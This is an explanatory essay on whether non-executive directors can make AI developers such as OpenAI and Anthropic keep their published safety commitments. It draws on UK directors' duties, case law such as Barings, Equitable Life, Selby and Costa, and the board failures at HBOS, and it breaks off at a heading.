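# Whether non-executive directors can enforce safety commitments at AI developers

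## Executive directors, non-executive directors and safety commitments

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. The board, usually elected by shareholders, chooses the chief executive and approves the strategy, and managers under the chief executive run the business from day to day. At frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, this includes deciding when a new model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published commitments about how they will make these decisions. Their executives are in a position to break those commitments. Some members of the board above them, the non-executive directors, have no management job and so no launch of their own to defend.

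### The board and its members

In 1992 the Cadbury Committee, which wrote the first British code on the subject, defined corporate governance as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled". The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) still opens with that definition. The code covers companies in the main UK stock-market listing categories, and a company may depart from any of the detailed provisions if it explains why. Under the code, the board sets the company's purpose and strategy, decides how much of each major risk the company will accept, and maintains the controls that keep risk within those limits. Management carries out the strategy. To keep these roles separate, the same person should not be both chair of the board and chief executive.

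An executive director sits on the board and also holds a management job, such as chief executive or chief financial officer. A non-executive director, usually called an "outside director" in the United States, holds only the board seat. According to *Executive vs Non-Executive Directors*, a guide from NEDonBoard, a British membership body for board members, non-executives typically work part-time, under a letter of appointment instead of an employment contract. On a unitary board, the British norm, both kinds of director sit together as "one decision-making body". Large German companies instead have a supervisory board above a separate management board. UK company law gives executive and non-executive directors the same duties.

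A non-executive director normally has no individual power to give orders, so they cannot tell an engineer to stop training a model or tell the chief executive to postpone a launch. They can ask questions, argue, and vote, and if enough colleagues vote the same way, the board's decision binds management. A board can also delegate some of its authority to a committee or a named director. Without such a delegation, a non-executive who loses the argument can do little more. Under the code, the board should record unresolved concerns in its minutes, and a non-executive who resigns over them should send the chair a written statement for the rest of the board. These steps put the concerns on record but do not delay a release.

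Non-executive directors have much more power when they act together. The Financial Reporting Council gives them "a prime role in appointing and removing executive directors" and wants the chair to meet them without the executives present.

An independent director is a non-executive with no tie to management or major owners that could sway their judgement. The British code has a list of warning signs, among them:

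- employment at the company within the last five years
- a material business relationship with it within the last three
- share options or performance-related pay
- close family ties to its directors, advisers or senior staff
- a role representing a significant shareholder
- more than nine years on the board

A British board may still call a director independent when something on the British list of circumstances that can compromise independence applies, but it has to explain why. At least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent. The distinction between non-executive and independent directors matters for AI companies because a large investor's representative counts as non-executive but may want to put a model on sale as much as the chief executive does. US companies also commonly pay outside directors partly in shares or options, and options are on the British list.

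The code binds neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Both are Delaware companies, so UK law and practice are mainly useful here for comparison. The description accompanying *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, identifies Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' financial interests.

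### Safety frameworks and the promises in them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of risk. These levels are usually defined by what a model can do. A model reaches one of OpenAI's levels, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. A safety commitment is a published promise about safety, in a framework or elsewhere, that is specific enough for the developer to keep or break.

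Three examples cover most of what the frameworks contain. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI commits to testing whether the models it covers may have reached a new tier of risk before they are deployed. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the level it calls High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing an assessment of the risks from its models every three to six months, such as its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August.

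Directors can more easily enforce a safety commitment when it is precise enough for a breach to be obvious. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended (Anthropic, 2026). The delay harmed nobody, and Anthropic thought the extra days had produced better tests. But anyone could tell from the dates that the company had missed its deadline, so a director could have raised it without any technical knowledge.

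In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's statement of intent may be sincere, and it may shape a lot of work inside the company, but it is hard to think of anything OpenAI could do next month that would break it.

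A goal can have a date and a measurable target without being a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It gave a method for judging success and said it had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it did so early, in October. Missing the goal would not have broken a promise, because Anthropic states in its policy that such goals "are not hard commitments". The company does commit to publishing the goals and reporting whether it met them, so a director could insist that it report but would have no grounds to insist that it meet the goal.

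Most of the promises that matter fall in between. "Sufficiently minimize" reads like a rule, as does OpenAI's undertaking not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. But somebody has to judge what is sufficient or acceptable, and two honest people could disagree about the same test results. One of Anthropic's promises requires even more judgement. If the company has a model able to automate AI research, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. These are still commitments, because some actions would plainly violate them. But a director who wants to hold executives to one must first win an argument about the facts, usually with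 people who know them better.

There is a reasonable case for loose wording. After its missed deadline, Anthropic concluded that the interval had been too short and had pushed its teams towards rushed tests, so it lengthened the interval to six months. It has also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models are too rigid. Both conclusions may well be right on engineering grounds, but each change also leaves a non-executive director with less to cite as a breach.

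### What it means to enforce a commitment

Enforcing a commitment means making executives keep it when they would otherwise break it. Much behaviour that is good for safety is therefore not enforcement, because executives choose it themselves. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). If the executives wanted the pause, it was not an example of enforcement. A board's ability to enforce a commitment is tested when the chief executive wants to release a model in breach of it.

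Advice is weaker than enforcement because the person advised can reject it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards for each model, and under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". A non-executive director who warns the chief executive in private is in much the same position, since the chief executive still makes the final decision. The warning may work, and good non-executives probably achieve a large part of their results this way. The British code describes their role as "constructive challenge".

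Punishment after a breach comes too late to enforce a safety commitment, because the model has already been released. A board can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders can sue. In Delaware, shareholders can also sue the directors themselves for failing in their duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up and monitor a system for reporting serious risks. But a credible threat of dismissal can change what executives do beforehand, and where it does, the threat counts as enforcement.

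### Five conditions for enforcement

A director needs five things in order to enforce a commitment.

1. **A commitment that executives cannot rewrite alone.** Otherwise they can change the promise first and then do what it used to forbid.
2. **Information.** Directors cannot stop a breach that they hear about only after it has happened, or never.
3. **A decision that must pass the board.** If executives can release a model on their own authority, there is no vote for a director to win.
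4. **Enough votes or a veto.** An outvoted director can object, and the release goes ahead.
5. **Protection from removal.** People who want the release can replace a director who stands in the way, and a director who knows this may give in before it comes to that.

All five concern power. A director could have all of them and still side with the executives, because the director agrees with them, defers to them or does not understand the technical case.

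OpenAI's safety framework shows that the danger of rewriting commitments is a practical one. Before April 2025 OpenAI had said it would release no model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the framework it published that month left open the release of even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that it was rewriting the framework again. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI had a decent reason to revise the framework then, since the 2025 version had left the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later. But that was also when it mattered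 most who had to agree to the new wording.

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Most of the revisions were minor, but version 3.0, in February 2026, was a full rewrite. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argues that a developer that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals and may leave the world less safe. Even if that argument is right, directors can no longer hold executives to the older, simpler promise.

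The two companies also differ in who must agree to a change. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy. At OpenAI, under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, executives and several senior staff may propose updates, and the company presents material ones to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", a weaker term than approval. Even a right of approval only stops executives from acting alone, and does not protect a commitment if the rest of the board agrees to change it.

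Directors can also be well informed about a decision without having the right to make it, as under Anthropic's procedure for risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. After deciding, they "promptly" share the decision, the report and the internal criticism of it with the board. However, the board must explicitly approve the report if the case rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other companies' models already pose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without Anthropic shares that elects a majority of the directors, must also approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, treats this as an additional commitment for special cases. It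 applies when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, and someone must judge what counts as major.

The conditions are not equally important, because a majority of the board can usually create some of the missing ones itself. It can demand the test results, or resolve that no model above a certain level leaves the company without its consent. If executives resist, it can replace the chief executive, though that is a drastic way to delay one model. A lone non-executive can do none of this. But the majority lasts only while its members keep their seats. Under the British code, every director should face re-election every year. This makes directors answerable to shareholders, but it also gives an owner with enough votes a regular chance to remove directors who refused consent.

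## UK company law gives every director the same duties

In the *Companies Act 2006*, Parliament imposed duties on "a director of a company", with no separate version for non-executives. A company can depart from a provision of the British code if it explains why, but it cannot opt out of these duties. Sections 171 to 174 contain the duties that matter most when executives want to break a safety commitment, while sections 175 to 177 deal with conflicts of interest and benefits from outsiders. Parliament based all of them on older judge-made rules and told courts to keep interpreting them in that light, so judgments from before 2006 are still relevant.

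### Powers, success and independent judgement

Under section 171, directors must follow the company's constitution and use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. The constitution consists mainly of the articles of association, the company's internal rulebook. A safety framework is usually an ordinary policy outside the articles, so a director who breaks it does not automatically breach section 171. If a developer wrote a safety commitment into its articles, such as not releasing any model before a named test, every director would have a legal duty to comply. Executives could not change the commitment on their own, because amending the articles normally takes three-quarters of the votes cast by shareholders.

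Under section 172, directors must act in the way they honestly consider "most likely to promote the success of the company" for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, they must consider, among other things, the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, the effect on "the community and the environment" and the company's reputation for high standards of conduct. According to NHS Wales' *Directors' duties and liabilities*, considering these factors is compulsory, but they rank below the company's success. Directors must therefore weigh danger to the public, but they may still decide to go ahead. A company can change this balance by adopting purposes other than benefiting its shareholders, which its directors must then pursue too.

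Courts do not replace a director's honest business judgement with their own. If a chief executive sincerely believes that skipping a test will help the company, and a non-executive sincerely believes that it will ruin the company, neither breaches section 172 by holding that belief, and a court will not decide which of them is right.

Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They can take advice but must decide for themselves whether to act on it, according to *General duties owed to the company* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Directors' duties* says that a director may not simply serve the shareholder who appointed them. A non-executive breaches the duty if they vote for a release only because the chief executive or a large investor wants it. This would be hard to prove, since directors rarely write down that they gave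 in.

Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, but they do not breach it by following an agreement that the company has properly made, even if the agreement restricts their future choices. A developer could therefore agree with an outside testing body to release nothing that the body has not examined, and its directors could keep that promise without breaching section 173.

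### How section 174 leads to different expectations

Directors must also use "reasonable care, skill and diligence". Section 174 measures this against an imaginary, reasonably diligent person who has two sets of knowledge, skill and experience.

The objective standard is the general knowledge, skill and experience that anyone could reasonably expect of a person "carrying out the functions carried out by the director". The subjective standard is the knowledge, skill and experience "that the director has". The word "and" joins the two, so a director must meet both. Unusual expertise can therefore raise what is required of a particular director, but inexperience cannot lower it.

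According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, courts traditionally expected a director to show only the skill of someone with that director's own knowledge and experience. A director who knew very little was therefore held to a low standard. Judges had moved away from this approach before 2006, and Parliament modelled section 174 on a test in the Insolvency Act 1986 that includes an objective minimum.

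Section 174 refers to a director's functions, so the same duty produces different expectations of different directors. An AI developer might have three directors who all owe this duty: a research chief who runs its safety tests, a non-executive who used to be a senior civil servant, and a non-executive who is a professor of machine learning. A court would expect the research chief to know which tests the framework promises, which ones staff have carried out, and what a strange result might mean, because running the tests is the research chief's job. It would not expect the former civil servant to interpret a biology evaluation, but it would probably expect them to know that the framework exists, to ask whether the company is following it, and to notice when the answer makes no sense.

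The professor has the same function on the board as the former civil servant but more knowledge. If the board papers contained a technical error that any specialist would catch, missing it might put the professor in breach of duty but not the civil servant. This is reasonable, but it means the non-executives best able to challenge a research chief also carry the most legal risk.

A non-executive's functions, which section 174 does not list, depend on what the company has asked the director to do. A non-executive who chairs a safety committee has more functions than one who only attends board meetings. A company could try to keep expectations low by giving its non-executives very little to do, but the cases suggest there is a limit to how far this works.

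### How far a director may rely on executives

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses. The government later asked the High Court to disqualify several of the bank's former executives from acting as directors. In the 1998 judgment, known as Re Barings (No 5), Mr Justice Jonathan Parker set out principles, quoted in the case note *In Re Barings Plc*, that courts have used ever since. Directors have "a continuing duty to acquire and maintain a sufficient knowledge" of the business. They may delegate work to managers and trust them "to a reasonable extent", but they must still supervise that work. *Barings Bank Case, Directors' Duties*, a University of Zurich case study, also quotes his warning that there is "no rule of universal application" about how much supervision is enough.

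Non-executives tested the limits of these duties in Equitable Life v Bowley. Equitable, a mutual insurer, had sold pension policies with a guaranteed rate of income. When the guarantee became expensive, the board cut those policyholders' bonuses so that the guarantee was worth nothing. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, ruled that this broke the company's constitution. The ruling meant Equitable had to find an extra £1.5 billion. Equitable sued nine former non-executives, partly for failing to get legal advice before awarding the bonuses.

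CMS's *Liabilities of non-executive directors* describes the non-executives' sympathetic defence. Equitable's actuaries had assured them that the policy was sound. They argued that it was unreasonable to expect them to find the problem in a single paragraph of the long and complex papers for a February 1996 board meeting, which some of them had not been due to attend. They asked the court to throw out the claims without a trial.

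In 2003 Mr Justice Langley refused to dismiss Equitable's claims against its non-executives before trial. A judge in 1925 had held that a director with no grounds for suspicion could trust an official to do their job honestly, but Langley thought this was no longer the law if it meant unquestioning reliance. Mondaq's *UK decision puts life company non-executive directors on notice* quotes his view that it was "plainly arguable" that a company could look to non-executives for "independence of judgment and supervision of the executive management". But he was deciding only whether the case deserved a trial, and he stressed that he did not think Equitable was right "or even probably right". Equitable dropped the claims in 2005, so no court found that these non-executives had done anything wrong.

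Even so, Equitable was claiming £3.3 billion, against liability insurance of about £5 million, and CMS expected legal costs alone to ruin or nearly ruin most of the nine. A court can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, but Langley thought it would do so before trial only in an exceptional case. (Delaware law lets companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness.) The risk of such a lawsuit may make non-executives ask more questions, but it may also lead sensible candidates to turn the job down.

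In Secretary of State v Selby (2021), the court did find against a non-executive. Mr Bamford, whom the judge called "a distinguished city man", was the non-executive chair of a company that marketed water-purification products. His role was to attract investors, and he spent one day a month at the premises, according to Stevens & Bolton's *A sobering tale for non-executives*. The other directors ran the business and used it for a VAT fraud, in which an importer collects the tax from its customers and vanishes before paying it to the government.

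When turnover jumped, Bamford accepted the explanation that the increase came from product trials, although trials would have cost the company money instead of bringing it in. When the tax authority wrote to him directly, he left the replies to the men committing the fraud. Mishcon de Reya's *The Court disqualifies experienced non-executive director* (2022) quotes the judge's answer to his defence: "proper delegation does not involve abdication". According to Mills & Reeve's *Disqualification of non-executive director* (2022), Bamford was still delegating after the Insolvency Service had outlined its case against him, and told it that another director was dealing with the matter.

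The court disqualified the three executives for between 11 and 14 years because they had caused or allowed the fraud. It disqualified Bamford for only four years, for failing to investigate. The law firm Machins observes in its account of the case that letting others run the company may have been a reasonable decision, but ignoring the sudden rise in turnover was not.

Bamford did not need expertise in water purification or tax to see that the explanation was odd. A blank line in a list of promised safety tests is a similar warning. Judging whether a completed test was any good is much harder, and Selby gives little reason to think a court would expect a generalist to do it.

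A non-executive who receives an explicit warning has even less excuse. CMS's *Delegation or abdication?* (2005) reports a 2005 case in which a court disqualified the deputy chair of Finelist, a former listed company, for three years. He also chaired its audit committee and had failed to deal properly with serious allegations about financial irregularities and the finance director's conduct.

### Directors who hide things from the board

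Directors find it difficult to supervise an executive who is deceiving them. The leading case is now Saxon Woods v Costa, which the Supreme Court decided on 14 July 2026. It did not involve technology, but its facts resemble a hidden breach of a safety commitment quite closely.

Francesco Costa chaired the board of Spring Media Investments, the holding company of a creative-services group. In 2016 the company and its investors agreed to work in good faith towards selling the business by the end of 2019. The company put Costa in sole charge of the sale, but he delayed it because he believed that waiting would bring a better price. The UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)* (2026), describes how he kept all but one of the other directors out of the process, gave the board the impression that the company was meeting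 its obligations, and did not disclose that his instructions to its advisers left out a sale in 2019. The pandemic then wrecked the business and ended the chance of a profitable sale.

The trial judge found that Costa had not breached section 172, even though he had misled his colleagues, because he genuinely thought he was helping the company. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2025, holding that the deception was dishonest and therefore not in good faith. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Costa's appeal on broader grounds. Lord Briggs held that section 172 requires directors to act in good faith as well as think in good faith. A director with a different view of what is best for the company must raise it with the other directors, and must not secretly pursue a strategy that conflicts with the one they chose. He thought the opposite reading would be "a recipe for chaos and paralysis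 in corporate governance".

Suppose a board has adopted a safety framework, and the chief executive thinks one of its tests is a waste of time. The chief executive has staff skip it and tells the board that testing is complete. After Costa, a sincere belief that the delay would let a rival take the market is no defence, even if the belief is correct. The chief executive breaches their duty by hiding the decision from the directors who were entitled to make it, and a court will judge that conduct objectively, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Thinking Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) emphasises.

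This is probably the best support in UK law for a non-executive's need for information, but it has gaps. Costa defied a decision his board had already made. If the board has never adopted the safety framework, or has let executives amend it as they please, there may be no board decision to subvert, although misleading the board could still be a breach. The duty also falls only on directors, so a head of safety who is not on the board owes duties as an employee instead. The courts were also slow, giving final judgment more than six years after the deadline Costa had ignored.

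### Who can sue a director, and who can remove one

Directors owe these duties to the company, so the company normally brings any claim for breach. The board usually decides whether to sue, as Napthens' *Shareholder derivative claims* explains. Directors who approved a release are unlikely to authorise a lawsuit over it. A lawsuit becomes more likely if control of the company changes or the company collapses.

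The alternative is a derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Before 2006, a shareholder usually had to show that the wrongdoers controlled the company and were blocking a lawsuit. Parliament dropped that requirement and allowed claims for carelessness, even if the director gained nothing from it, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*.

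The shareholder still needs the court's permission to continue. Under sections 260 to 264 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a judge first checks whether the written evidence shows an arguable case. The judge must then refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim, or if the company authorised the conduct beforehand or has ratified it since. Otherwise, the judge weighs factors including the shareholder's good faith and the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the dispute.

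A derivative claim can concern a "proposed act or omission" as well as one that has already happened, so a shareholder could in principle go to court over a safety commitment before a release. But the shareholder would have to learn of the plan in time, and the company could defeat the claim by properly authorising the conduct. Only shareholders can bring derivative claims, so a non-executive who owns no shares cannot.

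Shareholders who want compensation for themselves face a harder task, because directors owe them fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty, only where the two have a "special relationship". The High Court confirmed this in 2015 at an early stage of Sharp v Blank (discussed in Kemp Little's *When do directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders?*).

The full trial in that case ended in 2019, when the judge, Sir Alastair Norris, dismissed the claim. Some 5,800 Lloyds Bank shareholders had sought about £385 million from the bank's former chair and four former executives over its 2008 takeover of HBOS, a rival bank in deep trouble. According to the judge's summary, in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others* (2019), the directors had not taken on personal responsibility to each shareholder for what they wrote in stock-market announcements. They did have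 a duty of care over the document that recommended the deal, but the claimants failed to prove that the recommendation was unreasonable. According to Clifford Chance's *Lloyds Bank shareholders not misled over HBOS takeover* (2019), the document should have mentioned a couple of further matters, but leaving them out had not changed the result of the shareholders' vote.

The judge paid close attention to how the Lloyds board had made its decision. New estimates of HBOS's possible losses, up to £28.8 billion in a severe recession, arrived at about 9.30 on the evening before the meeting, after the board papers had gone out. The finance director presented the figures the next day, and the board discussed them and voted unanimously to go ahead. Nobody recorded the discussion in detail, though individual directors could remember the outline of their reasoning.

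An AI developer's board could be in a similar position if alarming test results arrived the night before a vote on a launch. Sharp suggests that directors who read the results, argue about them and approve the release are fairly safe from shareholder claims, even if the decision turns out badly. The claimants in that case failed to show that the directors had acted unreasonably, and section 172 leaves honest decisions about risk to the board.

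Under section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders can remove a director by ordinary resolution before the director's term ends, whatever the company has agreed with that director. An ordinary resolution needs more than half the votes (RWK Goodman, 2018), and the shareholders do not have to sue or prove any wrongdoing. They must give special notice and vote at a meeting, where the director can speak. The director can also have the company send every shareholder a written statement of reasonable length.

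That statement could help a non-executive whom shareholders want to remove for opposing a release. It puts the objection in front of every investor, which may change the vote in a company with thousands of them. In a company with one controlling owner, it goes to a person who has already decided. A company's articles can get around section 168 by giving a director's own shares extra votes on a motion to remove that director, which the House of Lords allowed in Bushell v Faith in 1970. But the provision has to be in the articles beforehand, and it wouldn't help a non-executive who holds no shares.

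### What the code adds for listed companies

The UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 gives non-executives a stronger formal position. It covers British and foreign companies listed in London as commercial companies or closed-ended investment funds. ICAEW's *2024 UK Corporate Governance Code* explains that these companies must apply the code's broad principles, but can either comply with its detailed provisions or explain why they have not. The Listing Rules require them to report on this, and their shareholders judge whether any explanation is good enough. The code does not cover private companies, including private AI developers.

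Under the code, independent non-executives should make up at least half the board and all of both the audit committee and the committee that sets executives' pay. They could use their control of pay to reward executives for keeping safety commitments, though the code does not require this.

The board should also appoint one of its independent non-executives as senior independent director, who acts as a sounding board for the chair and as an intermediary for the other directors and the shareholders. At least once a year, the senior independent director leads a meeting of the non-executives without the chair to assess the chair's performance. A non-executive who believes that the chair is protecting the chief executive can therefore go to the senior independent director. The senior independent director has no veto and can mainly bring together people who might otherwise object one at a time.

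Under Provision 29, which covers internal controls, the board should review the company's material controls at least once a year. These are its important procedures for managing risk, including operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. Under the 2024 version, the annual report should describe how the board did this, declare whether the controls were effective at the balance-sheet date, and identify any that were not, as the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC's) *Provision 29 Mythbuster* explains. This version applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, and companies will start reporting against it in 2027, according to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024).

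A listed AI developer would have trouble arguing that its pre-release tests were not a material control. If staff had skipped a test, the directors might have to disclose the failure or approve a declaration they knew was wrong. That gives a non-executive a good reason to demand evidence every year. But the board decides which controls are material, and the declaration covers them only as they stood on a single date, which may be months after a release. According to the FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024*, no outside auditor has to confirm the declaration.

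### A skipped safety test

Imagine a private UK developer that has promised in a published framework to test, before every release, whether the new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The board has approved the framework. The test takes three weeks, and a rival has just announced a launch. The research chief, an executive director, releases the model without the test. The board next meets a month later.

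The research chief should have told the board before the release that the company could not both keep its promise and meet the date, and asked the directors to choose. The Act would not have prevented the research chief from arguing that the test was useless. The board might have agreed and amended the framework openly, but releasing the model first took that choice away. If the research chief also told the board that all the required tests were complete, Costa would apply almost directly. An order from the chief executive would be no excuse, because section 173 requires each director to use their own judgement.

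The non-executive should have become involved much earlier. Under the Barings principles, they needed to know roughly what the framework promised and how the board would find out if staff missed a test. They could sensibly have asked somebody who did not report to the research chief for a one-page list, before each release, of every promised test with its date and result. The Act probably does not require anything so specific, but a non-executive who had asked for it would be in a much better position afterwards.

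The non-executive's duty to act depends on the information they received. If the research chief lied convincingly and nothing looked wrong, the non-executive has probably breached no duty. If the list had a blank line and the non-executive accepted a weak explanation, the case starts to resemble Selby. If the only sign was one sentence on page 180 of the board papers, the case raises the question that was left unsettled in Equitable Life. If an employee wrote to the non-executive about the missing test, the non-executive had to follow it up, as the deputy chair of Finelist should have done with the allegations he received.

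Under the standard model articles, which many UK companies use, any director can call a board meeting. A non-executive who learns that staff have not carried out the test can therefore call one and propose that the company withdraw the model until they have. The board has the authority to order this. Birketts' *Kids Company and the delegation of authority* explains that, in litigation over the failed charity, the court treated a chief executive's powers as delegated by the board and still under its control. But the proposal needs a majority vote to pass. The Act also does not require the board to consider a model release, so unless the company's own rules do, the vote may take place only after the public has the model.

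The company could sue the research chief for breach of duty if a majority of the board wanted to, but it would have difficulty showing a loss if the model sold well and hurt nobody. The company would then have lost little or nothing, and a claim for damages would hardly be worth bringing. If criminals used the model in an attack and customers left, the loss could be enormous.

A shareholder could ask the court for permission to bring a derivative claim against the research chief, and perhaps against a non-executive who had ignored the blank line. The court would have to refuse if the company had validly ratified the breach. A minority shareholder might instead petition for unfair prejudice, as Saxon Woods did against Costa. But Saxon Woods relied on a promise in a shareholders' agreement, and a framework on a website is a weaker basis for a claim. If the developer later became insolvent,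 the government could seek to disqualify both directors.

Directors owe these duties to the company, so the non-executive would have no claim of their own. People harmed by the model would have no claim under these sections either, and would need another ground, such as negligence.

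## UK banks after the failure of HBOS

Company law gives non-executive directors duties, but it gives them nobody outside the company to turn to when the rest of the board will not listen. Parliament has gone further for banks since the 2008 financial crisis, partly because of the failure of HBOS, whose purchase by Lloyds led to Sharp v Blank.

Halifax, a large mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. The new bank grew fast, lending heavily on commercial property and relying on financial markets for funding beyond its customers' deposits. On 1 October 2008, close to being unable to pay its debts, it sought emergency funding from the Bank of England. It lost £52.6 billion on loans and securities from 2008 to 2011.

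Two official inquiries examined the HBOS board. The first, by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), was *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*. It put the main blame on the chair, Lord Stevenson, and two successive chief executives, James Crosby and Andy Hornby. The second was by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave. These regulators had replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised HBOS until it failed. Their report, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), has much more detail about what information reached the non-executives.

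### What the non-executives knew

Every month the directors received the "Blue Books", about 100 pages on the bank's performance. The investor relations team, which wanted a growth story to tell the market, coordinated them. Staff put important messages in red, but often coloured so much of the text that the marking was useless. With minutes and other reports, the papers could run to many hundreds of pages, and they generally arrived about five days before a meeting. Meetings usually lasted two to three hours and had nine to sixteen agenda items. Even so, the directors told the regulators they had had enough time to read everything.

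Between 2006 and 2008 Peter Cummings, the executive in charge of corporate lending, repeatedly told the board that his loans were of good quality. Over the same period the board's papers included a growing list of very large loans to companies with weak credit ratings. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that anyone on the board challenged him about this. They also found no evidence of challenge when his division exceeded its lending targets two years running, or when the bank kept raising its limits just before it would have breached them. Raising a limit at that point is similar to an AI developer rewriting its safety framework shortly before a launch.

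Unlike the board in the Costa case, whose chair withheld information from it, HBOS's non-executives had many of the relevant facts, although the data behind them was poor. In April 2008 the Blue Book disclosed that 22% of the corporate division's credit ratings were out of date and that 60% needed attention.

The evidence on how much the non-executives challenged management is mixed. HBOS kept only summary minutes, so directors may have asked questions that the minutes left out. Most of those interviewed said Stevenson welcomed debate, and one non-executive, Sir Ron Garrick, called it "by far and away the best board I ever sat on". But Jo Dawson, a former group risk director, said Stevenson tended to give his own view of a proposal before inviting questions, and in 2007 the non-executives themselves asked for more debate. Several of them later rejected the regulators' conclusions, saying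 that the report "downplays the unforeseen and unforeseeable effect of the financial crisis on HBOS", according to City AM's *Former HBOS non-executive directors including then-chairman Lord Stevenson and Sir Charles Dunstone*.

The objection about hindsight has some merit, since the regulators admitted to using it. However, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated that losses in three divisions would have made HBOS insolvent even without its funding problems. Warnings about weak controls and dependence on market funding had recurred for years, and it seems unlikely that the board pressed the executives on them and left so little evidence of doing so.

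### Why their formal powers did not help

The HBOS board approved the bank's strategy, so the non-executives had a vote on the most important decision, but they were badly placed to judge it. Twelve non-executives, including the chair, served between 2005 and 2008. Only John Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America who joined in May 2007, had a background in banking. Two others had worked in finance, one at an insurer and one as a bank's head of legal and compliance.

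Garrick, who chaired the committee that reviewed risk controls in corporate lending, had been very successful in industry. He described his earlier knowledge of banking as "only in terms of companies borrowing and arranging overdraft facilities". Sir Charles Dunstone, who chaired the equivalent committee for retail banking, told the parliamentary commission that he relied on business experience and common sense. He agreed that the board would have to look to somebody else for a more informed view of risk controls. The board had few people to consult, since neither chief executive had much banking experience either.

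Mack recalled telling Stevenson and Hornby that he was worried about HBOS's liquidity, its ability to raise cash quickly, even though the bank met the regulator's rules. A generalist could have checked whether the bank complied with those rules, but would have struggled to see, as an expert might have, that they were too weak.

Directors also discussed many proposals one to one before meetings, and if they could not agree, the item came off the agenda and went back to the business. A non-executive with doubts might therefore never learn that a colleague shared them. This made it harder for the non-executives to act together, even if the purpose was only to save time.

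The non-executives also lacked a strong ally inside the bank. The board had no risk committee, and the group risk director reported to the chief executive. Three people held that job between 2005 and 2008, none for more than 18 months, and two of them had no previous experience in risk. Paul Moore, a former head of risk at HBOS, told the commission that senior executives had ignored his warnings. According to City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*, he wanted risk officers to report to non-executives instead, but said HBOS's non-executives were not always qualified for that.

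Finally, the board had no risk limit of its own to enforce, because until November 2007 HBOS had no group-wide statement of how much risk it would accept. Each division set its own limit, often in vague language, and the group's business plan was largely the divisions' plans added together. The parliamentary commission called the board's governance "the triumph of process over purpose". In terms of the five conditions, the decision went through the board, but the directors had no commitment to test it against.

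### The Senior Managers Regime

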